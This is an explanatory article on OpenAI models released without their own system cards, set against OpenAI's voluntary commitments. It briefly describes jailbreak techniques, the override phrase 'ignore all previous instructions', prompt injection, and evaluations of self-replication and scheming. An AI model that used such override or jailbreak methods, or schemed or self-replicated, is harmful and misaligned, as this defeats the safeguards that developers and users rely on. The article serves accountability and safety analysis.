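# OpenAI model releases that shipped without full system cards

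## What system cards are and what OpenAI promised about them

A system card is a developer's public report on the safety testing, known risks and safeguards of an AI model as people use it. OpenAI wrote one for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and another for the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and it has published one with most of its major models since. However, it released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1-pro, GPT-4.1 and o3-pro without cards of their own. GPT-4.5 did get a card, which at first described it as "not a frontier model", but OpenAI later removed those words.

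Writers use "frontier model" to mean the most capable models at the time, the largest, or the riskiest, and part of the dispute over the missing cards arises from these different meanings. The rest is about what OpenAI had committed to publish. Four documents from July 2023 to May 2024 are relevant to that question, though they differ in scope and none was legally binding.

### What a card contains

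System cards vary in length and layout, but some kinds of test recur. Two of these produce scores that readers can compare across models, and OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, a web page of such scores, briefly defines both. Disallowed-content tests check that a model refuses requests that break OpenAI's policies, such as requests for hateful material or illicit advice. Jailbreak tests use prompts written to get past the model's safety training.

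Red teaming is less regular. People inside and outside the company attack the model to find harmful behavior that no standard test yet measures. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's answers to a questionnaire for advanced AI developers, states that more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries tested GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024 that can hold spoken conversations. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months.

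*OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), a statement for a UK government summit on AI safety, gives two examples of how specific the findings can be. Red teamers put questions about weapons of mass destruction to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and GPT-4 sometimes cut the research by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to acquire such a weapon. Hired security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the source code was short, but was poor at turning them into working attacks.

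Since December 2023 OpenAI has also run Preparedness evaluations, which test models for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI sets the rules for these tests in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each had a scale of low, medium, high and critical. In cybersecurity, a model that made attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks would rate medium. One that could find and build valuable exploits against well-defended targets, without human help, would rate high.

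Testers were to rate each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them. The first rating included versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the misuse being tested, to measure the worst case. OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above medium on the second rating. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, would review the evidence and send recommendations to the company's leadership. Leadership could decide without the group, and the board could reverse leadership's decisions.

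In its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated the model low risk in three categories and medium risk in persuasion, as Neowin reported in *Inside GPT-4o*.

Some cards include work by outside evaluators. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. The card for o1, a late-2024 model that reasons at length before answering, includes results from Apollo Research and METR. Apollo Research tested for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend, and METR tested how well the model could carry out long tasks and AI research on its own. OpenAI has said that it reports such findings "where possible and relevant", so the company decides whether to include them.

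Cards also describe safeguards. One risk in the GPT-4o card was that the model might speak in an unauthorized voice, which could help an impersonator. Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* reports that OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices, trained it to keep to them, and added a separate classifier that checks the output as the model speaks. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice.

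### The model and the system around it

That classifier is part of the system around GPT-4o, not the model itself. The model is the trained network. The system, which is what customers use, also includes instructions, settings, tools, filters and access rules, and the staff and software that watch for abuse. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI wrote of testing and improving both the model and "the system-level mitigations around it".

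In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, sent to a US government agency in June 2023, OpenAI explained why it reports on systems. It argued that a system's effects depend partly on things other than the model, including who uses it, for what, and under which restrictions. Outsiders could reasonably expect information on those matters too.

A card for one system may therefore only partly describe another, even when both use the same network. A filter can make a model safer than its raw test results suggest. Changes around the network can also bring out more ability. The 2023 framework allowed for this by requiring testers to use tailored prompts and fine-tuned versions, which might reveal capabilities that a plain test would miss. Determining how much a given change matters requires testing.

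For small changes, OpenAI publishes a shorter document called an addendum, which extends an earlier card to a new version or a related model. It issued one in 2025 when it added image generation to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, where the company now keeps such documents, listed several more in the autumn of 2026.

### What a launch post leaves out

OpenAI announces a model with a launch post that describes what the model can do, what it costs and where customers can get it. A paragraph on safety may mention that OpenAI tested the model, but the post seldom specifies which harms it tested for, which version it tested, what the scores were or who outside the company took part. A system card supplies much of that information. It also lets a specialist notice a missing test or a score that has dropped since the previous model.

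OpenAI may have tested a model even if it released the model without a system card. In its 2023 comment, the company said that it runs automated safety evaluations on different versions of its models and uses the results when deciding which to deploy. But if OpenAI does not publish the results, outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well, did badly, or was barely tested.

System cards have weaknesses of their own. OpenAI writes them, selects most of the tests and decides when to publish. It published the GPT-4o card on August 8, 2024, almost three months after the model. OpenAI can also edit a card after publishing it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a public change log, which OpenAI used six days after publication to record a new caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". When a card has no such log, readers have to compare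 saved copies to find an edit.

### The White House commitments, July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI. Under the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, with those on dangerous capabilities included as far as a company can responsibly disclose them. They should also cover serious limits on performance, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The document does not use the phrase "system card", but the reports it describes closely resemble system cards.

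The words "within scope" narrow this commitment a great deal. A clause at the head of the list limits every model-specific commitment to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this explicit focus on frontier models notable.

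The clause plainly covers a new flagship that is more powerful than everything else on the market, and plainly excludes a small, cheap model that is not. Many other cases require judgment. The text defines neither "significant" nor a method for measuring overall power, so it is hard to classify a model that improves at programming and little else. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of each release. The first reading would require a report for any later model that beat GPT-4 and its contemporaries, while the second would require one only for a model that beat every rival then available.

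The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the text did not specify who would hold the companies accountable, and VentureBeat stated in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* that the commitments were not enforceable.

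### The statement before the UK summit, October 2023

Before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2, 2023, its government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. In its response, dated October 26, OpenAI called publishing system cards "a key part of our approach to accountability" and said it published them "for new AI systems that we deploy". OpenAI had used the same sentence in its June comment to the US agency, before the White House commitments existed.

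This is the broadest wording in any of the four documents. Read literally, it covers every new system OpenAI offers customers, because it isn't limited to frontier models or significant releases. OpenAI's practice at the time fitted a fairly broad reading, since it had just published a system card for GPT-4's ability to interpret images, an addition to an existing model.

The sentence is a weak promise, though. OpenAI described its current practice but did not say that it would always follow it. It also did not define when an updated model, or an existing model with a new setting, becomes a new system.

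### The Preparedness Framework, December 2023

The first Preparedness Framework sets firm requirements for testing but says almost nothing about publication. OpenAI committed to running evaluations before, during and after training, and again after a major algorithmic breakthrough or whenever effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. A new model trained with several times the computation of the last one would clearly require testing. A modest upgrade falls under a looser requirement to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", which left OpenAI to decide what counted as trivial.

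OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework mentions system cards once, in a parenthesis, as an example of the company's existing safety processes. OpenAI said it would maintain a frequently updated scorecard of risk ratings, but not that it would publish the scorecard with each release. The framework's provision on visibility concerns the board and OpenAI's staff. Releasing a model without a public system card therefore did not in itself break the 2023 framework. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it wrote of publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

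OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a beta version, and its sample scorecard had made-up ratings and the letter X in place of percentages. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was glad the framework existed but found it vague, and wrote that it depended on "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

OpenAI was one of 16 organizations that agreed to further voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) mainly added a commitment to publish a safety framework for severe risks, which OpenAI already had. The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, one of which was to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

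The text applies only to frontier AI, which it defines more broadly than the 2023 White House clause did. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that only equals the best is therefore included, whereas the 2023 clause required it to be ahead. A small model well behind the leaders is not covered. It is unclear whether the definition includes a model that equals the best at some tasks but trails at others, or an existing frontier model that a company sells with a new setting.

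The signatories did not set a format or deadline for the public report, even for models that met the definition. They also committed to be open about how they assess and manage risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to its benefit to society. On the day of the summit, OpenAI (2024) published a list of ten of its safety practices, which began with testing before release and did not include system cards.

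### Later wording and the six releases

OpenAI described its practice more narrowly in 2025. In February, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) said that the company regularly published system cards for "new frontier AI systems", whereas the October 2023 statement had said "new AI systems that we deploy". In April, OpenAI wrote in an answer to the Hiroshima questionnaire that it "typically" released cards for significant launches that advanced the frontier of capabilities or brought new risks. That answer lists cards for GPT-4.5 and even o3-mini, a small model, but not for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1-pro or GPT-4.1.

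The table lists the six releases in the order they first appeared. Two of them, o1-pro and o3-pro, are Pro settings, which are versions of a reasoning model that use more computation on each answer and cost more. The API is the interface developers use to build on a model, and is separate from the ChatGPT app.

| Release | Date | What OpenAI published | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 6, 2023 (preview) | Launch post, no card | None at launch |
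| GPT-4o mini | July 18, 2024 | Launch post with a short safety passage, no card of its own | Same safeguards as GPT-4o, whose card was still to come |
| o1-pro | December 5, 2024 (ChatGPT); March 19, 2025 (API) | Launch announcements and a card for o1, none for o1-pro | Presented as o1 with more computation |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | System card, later edited | Card issued; first version said "not a frontier model" |
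| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | Launch post, no card | "Not a frontier model" |
| o3-pro | June 10, 2025 | Release note that referred readers to the o3 card | Same underlying model as o3 |

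## GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, 2023 to 2024

Eleven days before launching GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI told the British government that it published system cards for the new AI systems it deployed. Since July 2023 it had done so for the image generator DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's ability to interpret images, each before the product reached ChatGPT. But it released GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023 without a card, and GPT-4o mini in July 2024 without a card of its own. OpenAI did offer a justification for GPT-4o mini, saying that the small model had the same safeguards as a larger one that experts had already tested.

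### The GPT-4 Turbo launch

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), calling it more capable and "the next generation" of GPT-4. Its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or more than 300 pages. The two versions of GPT-4 then on sale had windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of events extended to April 2023. Input text cost developers a third as much as with the 8,000-token version of GPT-4, and output text cost half as much. Developers could send images to a separate preview version, and OpenAI planned to add image input to the main model with its stable release.

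OpenAI called the November model, GPT-4 Turbo, a preview, but its use went beyond developers' experiments. *Generative AI as Development Platform*, an account of the conference where OpenAI announced the model, reported that it "now underpins ChatGPT".

OpenAI did not discuss the safety of GPT-4 Turbo in its launch post. It mentioned safety only in saying that it would open GPT-4 fine-tuning (extra training that customers do on their own data) to more developers as "quality and safety" improved. It also noted that DALL-E 3 came with built-in moderation, and it offered to pay customers' legal costs if someone sued them for copyright infringement.

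OpenAI gave no reason at launch for the missing card. The nearest thing to an explanation came 17 months later, when OpenAI told the G7 that it publishes system cards for models that advance the frontier or pose new risks. That standard does not clearly exclude GPT-4 Turbo. The White House commitments had named GPT-4 as an example of the industry frontier, and OpenAI was advertising GPT-4 Turbo as more capable than GPT-4. But a product announcement is not a measurement of capability, and the improvement may have been modest.

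OpenAI may also have conducted an internal review. Its October 2023 statement described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve models above a certain capability threshold before deployment. GPT-4 was the first model to cross that threshold. A more capable successor would presumably have needed approval too, but OpenAI did not mention the board in the launch post.

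### What the two older cards left untested

GPT-4 Turbo had no system card, but readers could consult two earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, covers an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards and the version that OpenAI launched. More than 50 outside experts helped test them. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to April 2023, so GPT-4 Turbo must have had further training after those tests. The card therefore describes a model closely related to GPT-4 Turbo.

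GPT-4's short context window affected some of the findings. OpenAI listed it, along with the model's tendency to invent facts, as a significant limit on its use in cyberattacks. GPT-4 could explain vulnerabilities only in code that fitted in its window, and GPT-4 Turbo's window was at least four times as large. The larger window did not necessarily make GPT-4 Turbo a better hacking tool, because it might not help with building working attacks, GPT-4's other weakness. OpenAI also thought longer windows could reduce privacy risks, because a model that works from documents its user supplies has less need of personal information from its training data.

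The evidence on self-replication was weaker. The Alignment Research Center had tested early versions of GPT-4 without being able to fine-tune them. The version OpenAI deployed had a longer context window and was better at solving problems, both of which had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that the center would need to test the deployed version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" of such risks. GPT-4 Turbo was even further removed from the versions the center had tested.

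The second card, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dates from September 25 and covers image input, which the GPT-4 card had excluded. Testers turned known jailbreaks into screenshots of text and replaced words in harmful requests with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". The model and a separate refusal system together refused 100% of a set of disallowed requests presented as screenshots, meeting OpenAI's internal target.

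These tests did not focus on weapons or self-replication. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V "inherits the assessment in those areas" from the GPT-4 card, because image input does not meaningfully change its capabilities there. This argument is reasonable for GPT-4V, which was GPT-4 with image input and the same training, but weaker for GPT-4 Turbo, which had newer training data and a much longer context window. Even the image results may not fully apply to GPT-4 Turbo, since OpenAI did not state in the launch post whether developers' requests to it would pass through the refusal system behind the 100% figure.

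OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, six weeks after launching the November preview of GPT-4 Turbo, so its testing rules came too late for that release. The rules would have applied to later versions of GPT-4 Turbo, but would not have required OpenAI to publish the results.

The GPT-4o card, published in August 2024, provides some indirect reassurance about GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and rated GPT-4o low risk for everything except persuasion. Models with similar abilities probably pose similar dangers, so GPT-4 Turbo would probably have earned similar ratings. However, this evidence arrived nine months after people had started using GPT-4 Turbo. It also makes GPT-4 Turbo's missing card harder to explain by capability alone. OpenAI wrote that it was sharing the GPT-4o card consistent with its White House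 commitments, although GPT-4o was no better than GPT-4 Turbo in those two areas. GPT-4o mainly added speech, and most of the card's discussion of new risks is about speech.

### The safety passage for GPT-4o mini

OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini, a small model, on July 18, 2024. According to the launch post, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), developers paid 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, over 60% less than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT for free users and many subscribers from the first day, which gave it a very large audience.

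OpenAI wrote four paragraphs about safety. The first described the steps it generally takes with its models. It filters the training data to remove hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information, then trains the model on human feedback to follow company policy.

OpenAI's central claim was that GPT-4o mini had "the same safety mitigations built-in as GPT‑4o". It wrote that it had "carefully assessed" these with automated and human evaluations, under the Preparedness Framework and in line with its voluntary commitments. It said more than 70 outside experts, in fields such as social psychology and misinformation, had tested GPT-4o, and that details would follow in a "forthcoming GPT‑4o system card and Preparedness scorecard".

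"Carefully assessed" could refer to GPT-4o or to the mitigations that the two models shared, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ran the evaluations on GPT-4o mini itself. The experts had tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI wrote only that their insights had helped make both models safer. The post gives GPT-4o mini's scores in mathematics, coding and image reasoning, but no safety test scores.

OpenAI said GPT-4o mini was the first model in its API to use a training method called the instruction hierarchy. A company that builds a product on a model writes a system message with the product's rules, and a user may try to override it by typing "ignore all previous instructions". The method trains the model to rank the system message above the user's. Olivier Godement of OpenAI said in BTW Media's *GPT-4o mini tackles the ignore all previous instructions trick*, "If there is a conflict, you have to follow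 the system message first." He added that OpenAI had been running evaluations and expected the technique to make the model safer.

OpenAI said the method helps the model resist jailbreaks, prompt injections, and attempts to extract its system message. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email. The method is probably an improvement, but it does not protect against a developer who writes a harmful system message. It also weakens the comparison with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o mini was the first API model trained this way, tests of GPT-4o as developers then used it could not show how well the training worked.

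In the last paragraph OpenAI promised to monitor how people used the model and to improve its safety as new risks appeared.

### The late GPT-4o card

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and published its system card on August 8. That was 87 days after GPT-4o came out and three weeks after GPT-4o mini did. Until then, readers of the GPT-4o mini post could not check the testing the post relied on.

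Only part of the testing covered in the GPT-4o system card took place before the model's launch in May, although Crowley (2024), in *OpenAI's GPT-4o*, described the card as showing how OpenAI tested the model before launch. OpenAI ran a last round of Preparedness evaluations before the launch, but outside red teamers worked from early March until late June, and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research did their tests after the text version was public. METR gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research judged the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

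Zach Stein-Perlman commented on the wait in *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that opened with "At last" and praised OpenAI for publishing. He pointed out that METR and Apollo Research had tested the model after deployment. He also wished that OpenAI had released its hacking tasks, or a random sample of them, as Google DeepMind had done with its own.

The card contains results for GPT-4o mini only in a set of language tests that OpenAI ran in English and five African languages. The table gives some of the scores as percentages of correct answers. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

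| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, English | 80.3 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| TruthfulQA, English | 53.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Yoruba | 28.3 | 35.8 | 51.1 |
| Reading comprehension, Yoruba | 28.3 | 44.2 | 60.5 |

GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older, more expensive model, in all four rows. The gap between it and GPT-4o ranged from about one point on easy science questions to 15 on TruthfulQA in English. The card has no refusal score, red-team finding or Preparedness rating for GPT-4o mini.

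Much of the red teaming had little relevance to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had asked the testers to concentrate on risks from speech, and GPT-4o mini launched with text and images only. For text and images, OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it had found no risks in GPT-4o beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. Apart from the Preparedness results, a reader looking for evidence on GPT-4o mini's text answers would therefore have to rely on documents about models trained in 2022.

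### Whether a small model inherits its sibling's results

OpenAI's argument for GPT-4o mini works well for dangerous capabilities. If a large model cannot do something dangerous, a weaker model of the same family probably can't either, so the large model's rating serves as an upper limit. GPT-4o scored well below the danger levels. In OpenAI's tests, it solved 19% of hacking-competition tasks at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level, with ten attempts at each task. It also failed all 100 self-replication trials. It only narrowly received a medium rating for persuasion. Its political articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional writers' articles in three of twelve cases, and not more persuasive overall.

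The upper limit holds only if the small model is weaker in the area concerned. Size is only a rough guide to that, because developers can train a small model heavily for one skill. OpenAI's 2023 framework acknowledged that improvements in different domains "do not necessarily occur at the same rate". The uneven gaps in the table are an example, although none of those tests measures a dangerous skill. Because GPT-4o was so far from most of the thresholds, GPT-4o mini was unlikely to have an unexpected dangerous capability. The same reasoning would be much less reliable for a smaller version of a model just below a high rating.

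A low price can add risks that a capability rating doesn't measure. The rating covers how well a model does a task, but some misuse depends more on how often someone can afford to run it. In the persuasion section of the framework, OpenAI warned that models could make content up to their level of ability "nearly zero-cost to generate". A scammer who needs a million passable messages may prefer a cheaper model to a more capable one.

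Resistance to misuse depends heavily on training and has no fixed relation to model size. According to OpenAI, an early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of cases, and the deployed version did so in 98%. For its biology tests, OpenAI also trained a research version of GPT-4o to answer risky questions without refusing. Training can thus strengthen or remove a model's refusals with little change in its general ability. This was relevant to GPT-4o mini because OpenAI planned to let developers fine-tune it within days of the launch.

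The same safety training may also work differently on a smaller network. A small model might miss a disguised harmful request that a larger one would refuse. It might also be too weak to follow an elaborate jailbreak, such as a request in code, which would make it harder to trick that way. GPT-4o's results don't show which effect is larger. Filters outside the model are easier to transfer, since a classifier can check requests and answers in the same way for either network.

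OpenAI knew how to check this kind of claim. It tested whether GPT-4o refused spoken requests as reliably as written ones by converting its text tests to audio, and found that refusals carried over well. Checking GPT-4o mini would have been easier, because the model took text and the tests needed no conversion. Some of the tools dated from GPT-4, for which OpenAI had built automated tests partly to compare models on safety.

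OpenAI may well have run such tests on GPT-4o mini, since it wrote in the web version of the GPT-4o card that it thoroughly evaluates new models before deployment. If so, it could have published the refusal scores in the launch post with the mathematics and coding results.

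## o1-pro, December 2024 to March 2025

OpenAI described o1-pro as a version of o1 that used more computation, whereas GPT-4o mini was a smaller network than GPT-4o, the model whose testing it relied on. OpenAI published a system card for o1 on December 5, 2024, the day it launched o1 pro mode, and wrote that the evaluations applied to the "full family of o1 models". But nothing in the card's text or tables is labelled as a pro-mode result.

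### Launches and prices

OpenAI first sold pro mode through ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription that cost ten times as much as ChatGPT Plus. In its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, OpenAI wrote that pro mode "uses more compute to think harder". Because answers took longer, ChatGPT showed a progress bar and notified users who had moved to another conversation. According to OpenAI, outside experts found the answers more reliably accurate and comprehensive, especially in data science, programming and case law. The post does not mention safety testing. Romero (2024) reported in *OpenAI Announces o1 Model And ChatGPT Pro ($200/Mo)* that Plus and Team subscribers also received o1 that day. Pro mode was exclusive to the new plan.

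OpenAI released o1-pro to developers on March 19, 2025, for $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI platform*, calculated that this was ten times the price of o1 and a thousand times that of GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.5, released three weeks earlier, cost $75 and $150, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is no longer the most expensive AI model*.

The March release also had no card or addendum, and OpenAI gave no reason. A spokesperson repeated the December description almost word for word in BGR's *ChatGPT O1-Pro Is OpenAI's Best And Most Expensive Reasoning AI* and added that many developers had asked for access.

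The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called o1 Pro the most intelligent model in the world. If he was right, o1 Pro was arguably "more powerful than the current industry frontier", the condition in the White House commitments. It is unclear from the commitments whether o1 Pro also counted as a new model or only as a new way of running o1.

### Four correct answers out of four

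OpenAI compared pro mode with o1 and the earlier o1-preview on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest; Codeforces, a programming competition; and GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. With one attempt per question, pro mode scored 86% on AIME and o1 scored 78%, according to *Higher Reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Beebom's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Pro* gives o1-preview's scores as 50 on AIME, 62 on Codeforces and 74 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 86, 90 and 79 for pro mode.

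OpenAI considered reliability the main strength of pro mode and used a stricter measure to show it. A question counted as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. For programming contests, which allow several submissions, OpenAI used the worst of four samples as each submission.

Requiring a correct answer on all four attempts can lower scores a great deal. A model with an 80% chance on every attempt gets four out of four only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). By the same calculation, o1's 78% on AIME would fall to 37% and pro mode's 86% to 55%, but they actually scored 67% and 80%. The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard for the model, and the questions evidently weren't. o1 almost always solved some and almost always missed others, and four attempts make little difference to either kind. The measure mainly penalizes questions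 that a model gets right only some of the time. Pro mode seems to have had fewer of these, since it lost 6 points under the stricter rule and o1 lost 11.

The comparison gave each model the same number of answers but not the same amount of computation. If o1 had made several attempts at each question and submitted its most common answer, it might have closed some of the gap.

### How a Pro setting can work

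Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A Pro setting can use more of it in two main ways. It can let the model reason for longer, so the model can check its work or abandon a failing approach. It can also run several attempts in parallel, which differ even on the same question because the model picks its words partly at random.

A system that makes parallel attempts must then turn them into one answer. It can take a majority vote, which works well for questions with short answers. It can have a second model score the attempts and keep the best one. For code, it can run tests and discard programs that fail. It can also give all the attempts back to the model and ask for a new answer that combines them.

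OpenAI has only partly explained how o1-pro works. It said that pro mode uses more computation and thinks longer. In *AMA on the 17th of December with OpenAI's API Team*, the developer danizord (2024) asked how o1-pro differed from o1 with its reasoning effort set to high. The team answered that high effort makes the model think longer in a single turn, while o1-pro uses techniques that go beyond longer thinking, but it did not name them.

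Two details in OpenAI's developer documentation are consistent with a design in which o1-pro makes several attempts in parallel, though they fit other designs too. In *o1-pro*, OpenAI explains that it offers the model only through its newer Responses API, to support "multi-turn model interactions before responding". The model also cannot stream its answer word by word, and a system that had to compare finished attempts would have nothing to stream until it had chosen one.

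OpenAI had not disclosed o1-pro's method, as *Higher Reasoning* noted, so outside analysts made informed guesses about it. Six days after the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed o1-pro's architecture. *Summary of SemiAnalysis o1 Reasoning Report* (jianyuh, 2024) lists techniques for exploring several lines of reasoning, including majority voting and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of partial solutions.

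### What repeated attempts add

If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so at least one succeeds about 94% of the time. A selector that always recognized a correct answer would therefore raise the success rate from 30% to about 94% without further training.

Real gains are smaller, partly because errors are correlated. A model that misinterprets a problem once will probably do so again. Suppose the 30% is an average because the model solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Eight attempts would then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% in total.

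Selectors also make mistakes, so the table adds one that picks a correct answer 70% of the time when at least one answer is correct.

| Eight attempts at 30% each | Perfect selector | 70% selector |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 94% | 66% |
| Half the problems never solved | 50% | 35% |

In the worst case shown, eight times the computation adds only five percentage points. A selector that picked at random would add nothing.

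Majority voting has a different weakness, because it amplifies the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time on a question, a majority of nine independent attempts will be right about 90% of the time. The chance of four correct answers in a row then rises from 24% to 66%, the sort of improvement that raises scores on OpenAI's reliability measure. But if the model is right 30% of the time and its wrong attempts all agree, the vote is right only 10% of the time.

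The effect on safety also depends on the selector. If a jailbreak gets a harmful answer from 5% of independent attempts and a refusal from the rest, eight attempts will include at least one harmful answer about 34% of the time. A selector that preferred detailed, helpful answers might choose that answer, whereas a majority vote would almost always produce a refusal. Longer reasoning might help the model apply its safety rules, or carry out a harmful request more competently. OpenAI's tests of o1 can't show which of these effects was strongest in pro mode.

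### What the o1 card covers

OpenAI (2024) wrote in the introduction to the o1 card that the card covered safety work on o1 and o1-mini. The card reports results for those two models, o1-preview and older models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI added, in the sentence about the "full family", that the production model's numbers may vary slightly with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt "and other factors". Pro mode could be one of those factors, but OpenAI did not mention it.

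Readers could easily think the sentence covered more than it did. *Higher Reasoning* said that both o1 and pro mode made fewer factual errors than o1-preview on two of OpenAI's tests. The card gives scores on those tests for o1 but not for pro mode.

Some of the tests resembled pro mode. OpenAI gave o1 twelve attempts at each hacking task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which is equivalent to having a perfect selector choose among the attempts. The model solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the college tasks and 13% of the professional ones. If pro mode only ran up to twelve attempts and chose among them, it should have done no better on average. For several multiple-choice tests on virology and nuclear topics, OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers. On coding problems from its own job interviews, it allowed 128 attempts and used the tests supplied with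 each problem to pick out working programs.

These results provide some reassurance about pro mode, but they don't cover longer reasoning or the unnamed techniques. OpenAI called its Preparedness results a lower bound and warned that "longer rollouts" might bring out behavior it had not seen. It was already selling pro mode, which uses more computation at answer time, when it wrote that such techniques would probably improve o1's software engineering score.

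Other tests allowed only one attempt. On BioLP-Bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols, o1 scored 33% to 34% and human experts averaged 38.4%. Pro mode added eight points on AIME, a mathematics contest. A gain that large on BioLP-Bench would have put it ahead of the experts, though mathematics results are a poor guide to laboratory work. OpenAI rated o1 medium risk for chemical and biological threats, arguing that it could not enable non-experts to create them because they would lack hands-on laboratory skills. More computation would not supply those skills, so pro mode probably deserved the same rating, but OpenAI could have tested this and published the result.

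OpenAI's rules did not clearly require the test for pro mode. The 2023 framework's doubling rule counted only training computation, so pro mode was subject at most to the looser requirement to catch non-trivial changes in capability.

### The dispute over which o1 OpenAI tested

A week after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card did not properly describe o1 either. He noted that o1 often scored worse than o1-preview, although users found it clearly better. For example, o1-preview solved 25% of the college-level hacking tasks, while o1 solved 13%. He concluded that OpenAI had tested an earlier, weaker version of o1 and published the scores under the released model's name.

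He thought this defeated the purpose of the tests. A low score from an older version gives only a lower bound on the danger, but a company needs an upper bound to decide whether a release is safe. He expected the final o1 and o1 pro to keep their risk ratings, or at most rise to medium in another category, but he wanted OpenAI to say so. He worried more that the same mistakes could one day hide a high-risk model.

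On December 11, thezvi sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the full o1 or to o1 pro. He had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of December 13. An OpenAI employee who uses the pseudonym Roon answered informally on X, confirming that some benchmarks had not used the release version. Roon said the tested version was worse at following instructions, and that Preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. He said he was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better.

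On December 19, OpenAI added a passage to the card clarifying the scope of testing. According to the current web version (OpenAI, 2024), the company ran the refusal, jailbreak and factual accuracy tests on the version of o1 released on December 5, and the Preparedness tests and outside red teaming on a near-final version. The two versions differed by "incremental" improvements in following formats and instructions, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

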